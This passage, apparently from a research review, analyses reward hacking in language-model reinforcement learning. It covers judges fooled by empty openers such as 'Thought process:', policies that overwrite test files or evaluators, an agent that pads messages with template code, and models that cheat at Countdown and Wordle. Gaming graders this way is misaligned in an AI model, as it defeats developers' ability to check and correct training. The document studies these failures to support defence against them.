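| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |

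The general-purpose judges made these errors although their instructions told them to answer NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

The averages hide two different patterns. The Llama judges accepted nearly any reply without content, so a policy trained against them could hardly fail to find an exploit. General-Verifier had a much narrower fault. On MATH it accepted a blank space 66.8% of the time but a full stop only 1.3% of the time, though neither contains anything about the problem. Acceptance also varied with the test set, as Claude Sonnet 4 never accepted the blank space on Multi-subject RLVR but accepted it on more than half of the MATH problems. Whether a reply is universal therefore depends on the judge and the set of prompts, and a developer who audits a judge on general-knowledge questions may learn little about how it will behave on mathematics.

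Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the problem either. Zhao and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with those of five human annotators on 500 real responses, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.88, close to GPT-4o's 0.90, while General-Verifier scored 0.70. A developer going by these scores would pick Qwen2.5 72B over General-Verifier, even though it accepted empty replies about seven times as often. The 500 responses were a model's attempts to answer the questions, so they resemble a same-source test.

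A policy does not have to produce one of the ten exact strings, because many similar ones also work. The researchers searched about 1.5 million short texts for ones close in meaning to three of the English replies and tried six of the matches on GPT-4o. "Let's do this step by step." passed on 50.0% of GSM8K questions, "Solution:" on 36.6%, and "Thought experiment" on only 4.8%.

### Judges that may answer the question themselves

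Larger judges were often easier to fool, but the evidence for this comes mostly from one family of models. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. The smallest accepted the fewest empty replies, but its verdicts hardly agreed with people's. The acceptance rate rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Agreement with people was 0.88 at 14, 32 and 72 billion, so the two largest judges were easier to fool than the 14-billion-parameter one without being measurably better at judging. The acceptance rates of the two Llama models differed much less (76.9% and 80.6%).

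The researchers tentatively explain the results for each model size. The smallest model probably just compares strings and outputs NO when they differ. Models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters can detect a loose similarity in meaning but cannot check details, so they output YES too often. The mid-sized models actually compare the two answers. The researchers suspect that the largest models tend to solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution. They sometimes saw Claude Sonnet 4 do this. Such a judge outputs YES whenever its own solution matches the reference, whatever the policy wrote.

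To test the idea, they removed the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, so the judge could not solve the question itself. The table gives the average false-positive rate over the ten replies.

| Test set | Qwen2.5 72B, with question | Qwen2.5 72B, without | Qwen2.5 7B, with question | Qwen2.5 7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
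| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |

Leaving the question out of the prompt greatly reduces the large judge's false positives on mathematics. With the question included, its rate was highest on GSM8K, the easiest of the three mathematics sets, and lowest on AIME, the hardest, as one would expect if it accepts an empty reply when it can work out the answer itself. Claude Sonnet 4 shows the opposite pattern, with 4.7% on GSM8K and 28.2% on AIME, so this explanation may not hold for every judge. It also does not cover NaturalReasoning, where the large judge still accepted half of the empty replies without a question to solve. The table reports only false positives, and a judge that always output NO would score zero throughout, so the table does not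 show how well the shortened prompt works on correct answers. Zhao and colleagues recommend that prompt for mathematics and warn that other subjects often need the question.

Asking the judge to reason before its verdict did not reliably help. Each judge wrote out its reasoning five times, and the majority verdict was used. For Qwen2.5 72B this lowered the average rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but for Qwen2.5 7B it raised the rate from 12.6% to 40.4%, and on GSM8K alone from 12.8% to 87.6%. Voting removes errors that vary randomly between attempts, but it does little about an error that a judge makes nearly every time.

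The counterpart of the watermark here depends on which explanation is right. If the judge reacts to the opener, the opener is the artifact, since text that begins "Thought process:" usually goes on to give an answer. If the judge solves the question itself, the response contains no misleading cue, and the artifact is the reference answer. That answer is nearly always right, so checking it in place of the response nearly always gives a YES. In both cases the fault is in what the judge learned, because nobody wrote a rule that accepts a colon. But the developers made the fault much worse by putting the question in the prompt, at least for one large judge on mathematics.

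### Retraining a judge on first sentences

Zhao and colleagues then tried to fix the fault by adding training data. They started from an existing set of 160,000 examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a verdict. They sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o mini write step-by-step solutions, and kept only each solution's first sentence. A typical sentence says that solving the problem requires finding the mode, median and average of some donations. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong, checked that none matched the ten test replies, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on the combined 180,000 examples.

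The repaired 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the ten empty replies 0.1% of the time on average, and 2.9% in its worst case. It agreed with the human annotators about as well as GPT-4o did, with a kappa of 0.90, so the repair had not made it reject replies indiscriminately.

How much of this came from the truncated answers is less obvious than the headline figure suggests. Another group had already fine-tuned the same starting model on the original 160,000 examples alone, and that judge serves as a control:

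| Judge, all based on Qwen2.5 7B | Average rate | Worst rate |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Fine-tuned on the original 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Fine-tuned on those and the 20,000 first sentences | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on labelled verdicts. The verdicts in those 160,000 examples came from Qwen2.5 72B, the same judge under which the policy had collapsed. The new judge presumably did not pick up the fault because the responses in the data were real attempts at an answer, on which Qwen2.5 72B is reliable. The truncated answers mattered mainly for the worst cases. Without them, the fine-tuned judge still accepted "Thought process:" on 10.9% of the NaturalReasoning questions, compared with 2.0% for the repaired judge. The larger repaired judge did slightly worse, with an average of 0.8% and a worst case of 5.4%.

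The tests of the repair also used fixed replies of the same kind as the training examples, such as an opener or a punctuation mark. Like HANS, they cannot reveal a weakness that nobody thought to test. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at phrases that usually come at the end of a solution, such as those where a model checks its own work.

Fine-tuning on verdicts can also make a grader easier to exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compares a small DeepSeek model with a verifier that other researchers had fine-tuned from it. The verifier was more accurate on ordinary responses (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted a response consisting only of an opening brace, "{", on 63% of problems, against 13% for the original model. For "Thought process:" the figures were 61% and 37%. The extra false positives must have come from the fine-tuning, so this is the clearest case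 here of a grader learning a shortcut in the literal sense.

### Newer judges

Zhao and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and much better ones have appeared since. One of these, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, was among the seven judges that Lyu and colleagues tested on 471 mathematics problems. The fourteen kinds of worthless reply they used included empty symbols, gibberish, bare claims that the answer is correct, and openers such as "Thought process:". The new Qwen model accepted essentially one of the fourteen kinds.

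That is a large improvement on Qwen2.5 72B, but the result covers only one recent model, one subject and one string for each kind of reply. Researchers had also published most of these replies before the model's release, so its developers may have trained it to reject them. Factors other than size and release date also matter. xVerify, a much smaller judge in the same test, has half a billion parameters and was built only to check answers, and it accepted no string on more than 0.4% of the problems. The test also included the small fine-tuned verifier that accepted the opening brace, so developers who use small open judges to save money still have to check the particular one they choose.

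Some kinds of judge seem to resist these replies because of how they are built. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which simple patterns fooled generative verifiers, which write their verdict as text, in up to 77.9% of cases, whether or not they had been fine-tuned. Discriminative verifiers, which output a score directly, stayed robust. In training, a policy learned to exploit a fine-tuned generative verifier but not a discriminative one.

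### Overwriting the tests

The grader for a coding task is usually a set of tests, so any fault in it comes from the people who wrote the tests or set up the environment, not from anything a model learned.

A common fault is that the tests check too little. In work that Gupta and Joshi review, an attacker allowed several tries found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests for 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Each patch is an instance-specific exploit, because a wrong fix for one bug is useless on another. Weak tests seem to do fairly limited damage in training. In one experiment in the review, a policy trained on leaky tests earned an inflated reward, but its accuracy on held-out problems was unaffected.

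The other fault is a design error in the environment's permissions. If the policy's code can change the test files or the scoring program, it can replace them with something that always reports success. This works on every task that uses the same set-up. The writable file is the counterpart of the watermark, because it has nothing to do with the programming problem but determines the reward.

Gupta and Joshi summarise two experiments of this type. In one, a policy based on the small model Phi-4-mini could overwrite the evaluator. Its early attempts failed and became rarer, but later ones succeeded. By the end it hacked the evaluator in 99.9% of its responses and really solved only 1.2% of the problems. In the other, Khalifa and colleagues let policies overwrite the test harness. Hacking took hold in two of eight cases with reinforcement learning alone, and in two of six where earlier fine-tuning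 had primed the model for it. It peaked at 80 to 90% of responses. The researchers built the loophole into this second experiment on purpose, so its figures show what a policy does with such a loophole but are little evidence of how often real training environments contain one.

A universal strategy can also exploit a checker when the policy has no access to the checker's files. Gupta and Joshi describe a benchmark of logic puzzles in which the policy has to find a general rule that explains why some examples have a certain label. The checker tests only whether the policy's output gives the right labels. Policies trained on the benchmark learned to list each example's label instead of stating a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The labels correspond to the watermark, and the mistake is in the checker's design, since a correct rule normally produces the right labels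 but isn't needed to produce them.

By contrast, some systematic programming errors are of little use to a policy. One mathematics checker in the review accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more. A policy can exploit this error only on problems with large answers, and only if it has already nearly solved them.

### Template code in a message to the user

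Some graders combine a program with a language model judge. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Meta in which an AI agent does errands in a simulated smartphone with apps for email, contacts and a calendar. The verifier ignores actions that only read information. It checks each action that changes something against a list of correct actions, including their order and timing. Ordinary code checks details that must be exact, such as which email the agent replied to, and a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, judges whether free text is equivalent to the correct text.

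The researchers also used this verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning, and the agent learned to exploit an early version of it on Search tasks, which typically involve questions such as which city most of the user's friends live in. These tasks require a lot of reading, but the only action that counts is the final message to the user. An agent that sends a single message therefore passes nearly all the exact checks automatically, and the verdict depends on the language model's assessment of the text.

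The agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex strings that looked like code. In the example that Froger and colleagues print, it was supposed to name the contact with whom the user had the most calendar events. The message begins as if to give the name, but continues with a long tangle of nested template commands, like those web pages use to fill in values, and never names anyone. The judge accepted it. Froger and colleagues say that such strings overwhelmed the judge, but they do not analyse why. They also do not report how many of the Search tasks the trick worked on, so it is unknown whether the exploit was universal.

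The artifact is the code-like text, and as with "Thought process:", the weakness was in a trained model that nobody had taught to accept it. On Search tasks the verifier relied almost entirely on this judge, so the judge's mistake was enough to earn the reward. On tasks with several actions, the exact checks would still have caught many failures. Froger and colleagues added a second question for the language model, about the style of the message regardless of the task, and this stopped the exploit in later experiments.

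The verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 hand-labelled runs, and 99% of the runs it accepted were real successes. A language model that received all the criteria in one prompt and judged the whole run agreed with the labels on only 72%, and just 53% of the runs it accepted were successes. These figures support splitting the work between code and a judge. They are weaker evidence about exploits, because the agents that produced the runs had not trained against the verifier and so had no reason to write messages full of template code.

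## 2025 to 2026: finding an exploit by exploration and finding one in a fixed dataset

The Gaia2 agent could exploit its verifier only because it sometimes wrote messages that looked like code. A classifier's exposure to a shortcut doesn't depend on its own behaviour. A fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag before training began, so the classifier saw the tag on every pass through the data. But a classifier can learn only the artifacts in its dataset, and it would not have learned to look for the tag if no horse picture had carried one.

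A language model writes a response one token at a time and gives almost every token some probability at each position. In principle, a policy can produce any response, including every response its grader wrongly accepts. But training cannot reinforce a response until the policy has sampled it.

### How long a rare exploit takes to appear

Suppose a run samples 256 responses per step, and the policy writes a certain exploit once in 100,000 responses. If the exploit works on every prompt, any response can contain a working example, and the first one appears after about 390 steps on average. The chance that one appears within 1,000 steps is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^256,000, or 92%. If the exploit works on only one prompt, which the run samples four times, the chance that it appears in those four responses is 0.004%.

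| Probability per response | Average wait if it works on every prompt | Chance within 1,000 steps if it works on every prompt | Chance if it works on one prompt, sampled four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 steps | nearly 100% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 390 steps | 92% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 10 million | 39,000 steps | 2.5% | 0.00004% |

This compares single exploits. If a grader had a different instance-specific exploit for every prompt, the policy would come across one of them as often as it would a universal exploit. With 64 new prompts per step, it would find two or three in 1,000 steps. But it may never see those prompts again, whereas a universal exploit can earn the same reward on every later prompt.

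### One appearance is not enough

Lyu and colleagues measured how often a policy has to produce an exploit before training takes it up. They define the exposure of a worthless reply as the expected number of times per step that the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. This equals the number of responses per step multiplied by the policy's probability of writing the reply and the judge's rate of accepting it.

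Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, gave such replies in only 19 of 174,760 responses to mathematics problems, counting all fourteen kinds. Even a judge that accepted all of them would have given an exposure below 0.03, and unmodified policies learned no exploit in 300 steps. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, replacing some with worthless replies so that each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples.

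An exploit then took hold in 12 of 33 runs. In all 12, the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of those runs and was the policy's most frequent reply in only 2. No exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in these runs. Each successful exploit earned between 234 and 804 rewards before taking hold, and the time this took was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure. At an exposure of 0.03, earning even 234 rewards at the starting rate would take 7,800 steps, although the rate rises as the policy learns.

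This resembles a result about classifiers from Hermann and colleagues, who found that a nonlinear network favours the feature with the larger product of availability and a measure of predictivity. Here, the policy's probability of writing a reply corresponds to availability, and the judge's acceptance rate corresponds to predictivity. The two derivations have nothing in common, so the resemblance may be superficial.

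Exploits also became established only on hard problems, which the original policy solved once or twice in eight tries. An accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as much advantage on these problems as on easy ones, as expected from an algorithm that compares each response with the rest of its group.

The starting rate is a less reliable guide across different runs. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems whose graders had one of two loopholes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the responses exploited the loophole. A policy that hacked more at the start did not always reach onset sooner. With the same starting policy, onset depended on the learning rate, and it came earlier with more responses per prompt or with easy prompts placed before hard ones. This is consistent with Lyu and colleagues'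 ranking, which compares exploits within one run, where these settings are the same.

The onset also depends on chance. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict the median onset for a larger model in eight unfamiliar set-ups. The simulator's relative error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same set-up, which shows how much the onset varies between identical runs.

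At the other extreme, a random search in Ray (2026), *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, used only the rewards from a deliberately faulty checker and found an accepted wrong response within two tries in 94 of 100 trials on mathematics answers and 98 of 100 on structured commands for software tools. But the search drew from a fixed pool of ready-made responses, and in a related test the same checkers accepted 83% and 87% of the wrong responses they received. The experiment therefore shows that these checkers accepted many wrong responses, but not how soon a language model would write such responses by itself.

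### Feedback after discovery

Once an exploit earns rewards regularly, the policy's own samples start to work in its favour. Moya and colleagues divide responses into correct ones, rejected ones and hacks, their word for false positives. V is again the pass rate, and h is the share of hacks among the accepted responses. For each group there is a direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. If these directions are g_C for correct responses, g_H for hacks and g_R for rejected ones, the log odds of a hack among accepted responses, log(h/(1 − h)), change at the rate

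V(1 − V) × [(g_H − g_C) · (g_C − g_R) + h‖g_H − g_C‖²]

The first term in the brackets, called leakage, is positive if a change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. It can also be negative. The second term, the hack bias, is never negative. It is proportional to h, so if the directions stay the same, a larger share of hacks now means more pressure towards hacks later.

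The smallest case has one prompt and three responses, one of each kind, each with its own parameter. Leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is 2h, so the brackets contain 2h − 1. The share of hacks grows if they make up more than half of the accepted responses and shrinks if they make up less. At a pass rate of 0.5, the log odds rise at a rate of 0.05 when h is 0.6 and 0.2 when h is 0.9.

The vote among training examples in the two-feature classification task also had a threshold of one half. The dataset in that task is fixed, so the exceptions to the shortcut gradually weaken it. A policy trains on its own latest responses, so as it writes fewer correct answers, the data contains fewer examples that could move it back toward them.

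The threshold can differ from one half because parameters affect more than one response. Moya and colleagues trained simple policies in an artificial setting with different starting shares of hacks, h. When h started at 0.1, correctness rose along with the reward. At 0.3 it rose and then fell, and at 0.5 it fell throughout. They also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were right. They first fine-tuned the model on correct answers and hacks in equal proportion. After reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

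The formula assumes that hacks already have some probability and that training follows the exact gradient, which includes every possible response, however rare. A real run estimates the gradient from a few hundred samples, so the analysis describes what happens after the run discovers a hack but not how long discovery takes.

A similar pattern can occur without training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that two of five models never cheated in *Wordle* games where they could access the solution. The other three often played several games before they first cheated, but after that they almost always cheated again. Their parameters never changed, so they must have been responding to the record of earlier games in their context.

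### Which errors delay training and which ruin it

Egashira and colleagues planted errors in an otherwise perfect checker, so they knew exactly which errors the policy could find. The problems were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with new problems at every step. The table gives the share of correct answers on 500 further problems. Before training, that share was 20.6% for Qwen and 16.2% for OLMo.

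| Planted error | Effect on training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of the wrong answers | delay | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of the right answers | delay | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formula marker | delay | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | plateau | 69.2% | 54.3% |
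| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | plateau | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | collapse | 0.6% | 2.0% |

In a delay, the policy improves more slowly but ends up close to where it would have been. In a plateau it stops improving early, and in a collapse it loses the ability it had. Random errors only delayed training. Checkers that wrongly rejected a format also did little damage, because the policy learned to avoid it. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English did not stop Qwen, which switched to Chinese.

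The plateau under the 10% tolerance occurred because the checker was accepting nearly every response by about step 50, which left nothing to learn from.

"Certainly" and "python" are harder to tell apart in advance. Both are universal exploits, since either word makes any response pass on any problem. With "Certainly", the policy lost some accuracy but usually still did the sum properly after opening with the word. With "python", it lost nearly all its accuracy because it began to write Python code followed by an invented output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054, and the right answer is 79.637.

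To test this explanation, the researchers defined the conditional advantage of a phrase. They scored the starting model's responses with a perfect checker, compared each with its group as GRPO does, and averaged the result over the responses that contained the phrase. A positive value means that responses with the phrase are right more often than the rest. They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a checker that accepted any response containing a certain three-word phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern:

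| Rewarded phrase | Share of starting responses with the phrase | Conditional advantage | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The policy rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions and never gave an answer. "Let me verify" was about as bad a sign at the start but half as common, and the policy stopped writing it, so training went almost as well as with a perfect checker. The two phrases with a positive conditional advantage both led to plateaus. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related result for judges that score responses against a list of criteria. The onset of hacking varied a lot with the kind of bias planted in the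 judge and was linked to how closely that bias was tied to the task.

Every phrase in the OLMo experiment appeared in 5% to 15% of the starting responses. At 5%, about 13 responses per step contain the phrase, so even the "rare" phrases were in the data from the first step. The experiment compares exploits that the policy had already found and provides no evidence about those it might write once in 100,000 responses.

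The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted the outcome. "Python" caused a complete collapse although the initial rate was very low. The researchers also halved the tolerance for near misses by accepting only those above the right answer, or only those below it. This checker made strictly fewer mistakes at the start than the symmetrical one, but the policies ended up worse, especially OLMo, perhaps because the rewards consistently pushed the answers in one direction.

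How much the policy exploited an error also depended on what it tended to write. When the checker accepted any response within a certain range of lengths, the policy exploited the error most if the range was around 300 tokens, close to the average length of its responses under a perfect checker. Exploitation also depended on how certain the reward was. If "python" passed only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the policy did not exploit the word at all. The results for "python", "Certainly" and the tolerance were similar over three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. However, the task was arithmetic and each error was a simple rule written by the researchers, so the results could differ for a real judge with several overlapping faults.

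### A few cheating examples in the training data

Lyu and colleagues deliberately put exploits into their policy's fine-tuning data. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that this can also happen by accident. Theirs is the experiment on overwritten tests that Gupta and Joshi review. In the Countdown game, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the numbers and a space for the solution and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. It can therefore solve the puzzle, change the target, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The true reward is easy to compute, but the researchers used it only for evaluation.

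The six models that never took up the loophole under reinforcement learning alone became better at the puzzles instead. The researchers then fine-tuned these six on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, which is a common way to filter such data. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed because o4-mini cheated when it couldn't find an answer. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated, but most began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Cheating became the dominant strategy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. It stayed below 20% in two smaller models, and Llama3.1-8B hardly cheated at all.

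The researchers repeated the process with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after removing the cheating examples. Cheating stayed near zero throughout the run, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, its best result under any condition. This is strong evidence that the few bad examples caused the cheating.

These results fit the discovery arithmetic. Khalifa and colleagues used 32 prompts and eight responses to each, so a policy that cheated 1.2% of the time would cheat about three times in each step. That is slightly above the lowest exposure at which Lyu and colleagues saw an exploit take hold, but the tasks are too different for the match to be strong evidence. A model trained to imitate data with 1.2% cheating should cheat about 1.2% of the time, whereas reinforcement learning doesn't hold the rate at its starting value and can raise it to nearly 100%.

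The bad examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini rewrite tests, cheated by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the two models that found the loophole by themselves, changed the target instead. Given 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, it tried several sums, failed, and set the target to 175, which is 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. This differs little from an honest attempt, which may be why the model found it unaided.

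To find out how much contamination is needed, the researchers fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheating. All three models began cheating earlier when the set contained more cheating examples. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the proportion of cheating examples matters and not the absolute number. But every set was the same size, so the number rose with the proportion, from 100 to 400, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Puzzlingly, with 5% contamination, Qwen2.5-3B ended up cheating about 19% of the time, compared with about 60% after reinforcement learning alone. The honest examples, which made up the other 95% of the set, may have reduced cheating, but the two figures come from different experiments.

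### A cue that predicts and an act that causes

The tag on the horse pictures and the rewritten test both correlate with success in training, but only the rewritten test causes it. The tag correlates with the horse label only because of how someone collected the pictures, so collecting them differently can weaken the link. Similar links weakened when Zech and colleagues gave two hospitals the same pneumonia rate and when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of the training levels.

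Writing the word "python" causes the checker to accept the response. In effect, the policy runs an experiment each time it answers, because it chooses what to write and the grader's verdict depends on that choice. Varying the prompts repeats the experiment under new conditions and gives the same result. Egashira and colleagues' policies saw about 32,000 different problems, none twice, and still collapsed. A classifier would be unlikely to keep relying on a false cue across that much variety, provided the cue varied too.

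More exploration does not help either, because it brings more rewards from the same faulty grader. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a theorem to this effect. In its example, a robot gets a high reward for standing in the shower. The robot might suspect an error and bake cakes instead, but it cannot rule out that the shower reward is right and the cake reward is the error. No strategy is safe without some assumption about what the errors look like. Moya and colleagues' proof about training records establishes a version of this for language models, and the frozen reward models in the Atari experiments showed it in practice.

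The contrast is less sharp for exploits that work on only some prompts. These are partly like a tag, because their success depends on which prompts the developers chose. Claude Sonnet 4 often accepted a blank space on MATH but never on Multi-subject RLVR, so adding questions like those in Multi-subject RLVR would lower the average reward for a blank space. The contrast also doesn't apply to cues in the prompt, such as the web-index label that triggered needless searches. The policy does not choose its prompts, so varied data should help there as it does with classifiers.

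A learned grader can turn a correlated cue into a causal one. In Singhal and colleagues' preference data, length was only correlated with winning. But when a policy was trained against reward models that had learned to score length, writing more text did cause a higher reward. No variety of questions would have revealed that people had cared about something else.

### Mistakes that more exploration corrects

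Exploration does correct one common error, overrating an action because of a lucky result. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) studied this error in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns from a fixed record of past actions and rewards and can't try anything new. In the paper's simplest case, each action has a true average reward, and each try returns that average plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. After N tries of an action, the estimate of its average reward has a standard error of 1/√N.

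Suppose the record contains 100 tries of a good action, whose true average reward is 0.5, and one try of each of 20 useless actions, whose true average reward is 0. The estimate for the good action will be close to 0.5. Each useless action has a 31% chance of beating 0.5 by luck, so there is a 99.9% chance that at least one will. An algorithm that picks the action with the highest estimate will almost certainly choose a useless one, because those actions are rare in the data. Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation, since the choice and the error in the estimate come from the same record.

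Their remedy, pessimism, subtracts a penalty from each estimate, and the penalty is larger for actions with fewer tries. With a penalty of 3/√N, the good action scores about 0.2. A useless action needs a lucky result above 3.2 to beat it, and the chance that any of the 20 gets one is about 1.4%. Jin and colleagues prove that, with a suitable penalty, the loss depends only on how well the record covers the best actions. Instead of a penalty, many algorithms that can explore add a bonus to actions with few tries.

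The bonus makes sense there because further tries correct a lucky estimate. If the algorithm chooses the overrated action 99 more times, its estimate will fall to about 0, give or take 0.1, and it will switch to another action. Jin and colleagues prove their results only for fixed datasets, but this correction follows from the standard error, which shrinks with every try. Egashira and colleagues' random errors are a similar case in language models. Even when the checker accepted half of all wrong answers at random, no particular wrong answer kept its reward for long, and Qwen still reached 82.2%.

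These lucky estimates come from having too little data, so they are closer to overfitting than to a shortcut such as the horse tag. A universal exploit persists with more data, as a shortcut does. An algorithm that keeps trying the exploit will become more certain of its reward, and it will be correct, because the grader does give that reward.

### Exploits that the policy never samples

None of this matters if the policy never writes the exploit. Egashira and colleagues repeated their experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. With the checker that accepted "python", its training looked the same as with a perfect checker, because it never wrote the word. The hole was as large as before, and it did no harm. (The same model did worse than the base models when the checker accepted "Certainly", and it collapsed under most of the tolerances for near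 misses, so it was not generally safer.)

A second error in the grader can also keep a model from finding an exploit. One checker accepted wrong answers containing "Certainly" but rejected every response in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, so it rarely wrote "Certainly", and its training was only delayed. OLMo collapsed under the same checker.

Narrow exploration protects a policy from an exploit only if the policy does not already tend to write it. In one small grid environment in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), agents were supposed to complete laps of a track marked with arrows, and they earned a reward for stepping onto an arrow in the right direction. They found at once that they could earn it repeatedly by going back and forth on a single arrow. They never sampled a full lap, so training could not reinforce one. The study attributes this to the models' initial competence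 at reading the grid, which let them go straight for the nearest reward.

It is also hard to rule out in advance that a policy will write an exploit. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses from each starting policy, which was enough to find every exploit that could take hold in their runs of 300 steps. If an exploit has a probability of 1 in 100,000, a sample of 4,000 has only a 4% chance of containing it, while a run of 1,000 steps with 256 responses per step has a 92% chance.

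## 2026: which grader errors training amplifies

Studies from 2026 disagree about whether a policy that occasionally writes an exploit will write it more often, about as often, or hardly ever as training continues. Some found that grader errors only slow training, or that the base model already produced the wrong responses that the grader later rewarded. Others found that training amplifies exploits. Egashira and colleagues' policies collapsed under a checker that rewarded the word "python", and some of Khalifa and colleagues' policies went from almost never cheating at Countdown to cheating most of the time. The studies used different kinds of error, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

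### Errors that strike at random

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of simple Python problems with three tests each. With a chosen probability, they reversed all the test results for a whole group of responses, turning passes into failures and failures into passes. They redrew this noise each time a problem came up. Without noise, training raised the model's score on 90 other problems from 0.487 to 0.890. Reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered the final score by less than one point and reversing 30% lowered it by about two, but at 40% the score dropped substantially. These estimates are rough, and at 20% the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse than clean training to 1.8 points better.

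The way GRPO scores a group explains this tolerance. Reversing every result in a group turns each response's advantage A into −A. If this happens to 20% of the groups, the average advantage is 0.8A − 0.2A = 0.6A, so the updates still point the right way but are smaller. At 40% the average is 0.2A, and at 50% it is zero.

Reversing a whole group is also an unusually mild error, because it never rewards one particular wrong answer consistently. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of individual responses 10% of the time, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 without noise, though the 0.864 comes from only two runs. They also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. In one run each, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Unlike random reversals,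 the judges' mistakes presumably depended on the code, and the researchers say that their planted noise does not represent a grader's persistent blind spots.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, provide a theory for results of this kind. Suppose a grader accepts right responses at a rate TPR (the true-positive rate) and wrong ones at a rate FPR (the false-positive rate). The difference, J = TPR − FPR, is known as Youden's index. Right responses earn J more than wrong ones on average, so GRPO makes them more common whenever J is positive. If p is the share of wrong responses to a prompt, it changes at the rate

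−η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the reward. A grader that accepts 90% of right responses and 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.6, so p still falls towards zero, only more slowly than with a perfect grader. If J is negative, the wrong responses take over. Rad and colleagues observed this switch when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with artificial noise. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

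The formula uses one average acceptance rate for all wrong responses, which can hide an exploit. Under Egashira and colleagues' "python" checker, J was close to 1 at the start and could never become negative because right answers always passed, yet the policies collapsed. A wrong response containing "python" received the same reward as a right answer, and J was high only because the policy's other wrong responses failed. Rad and colleagues note that the two rates can change as the policy changes, but here J would stay positive until every wrong response contained the word.

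### Tests that accept the same wrong program every time

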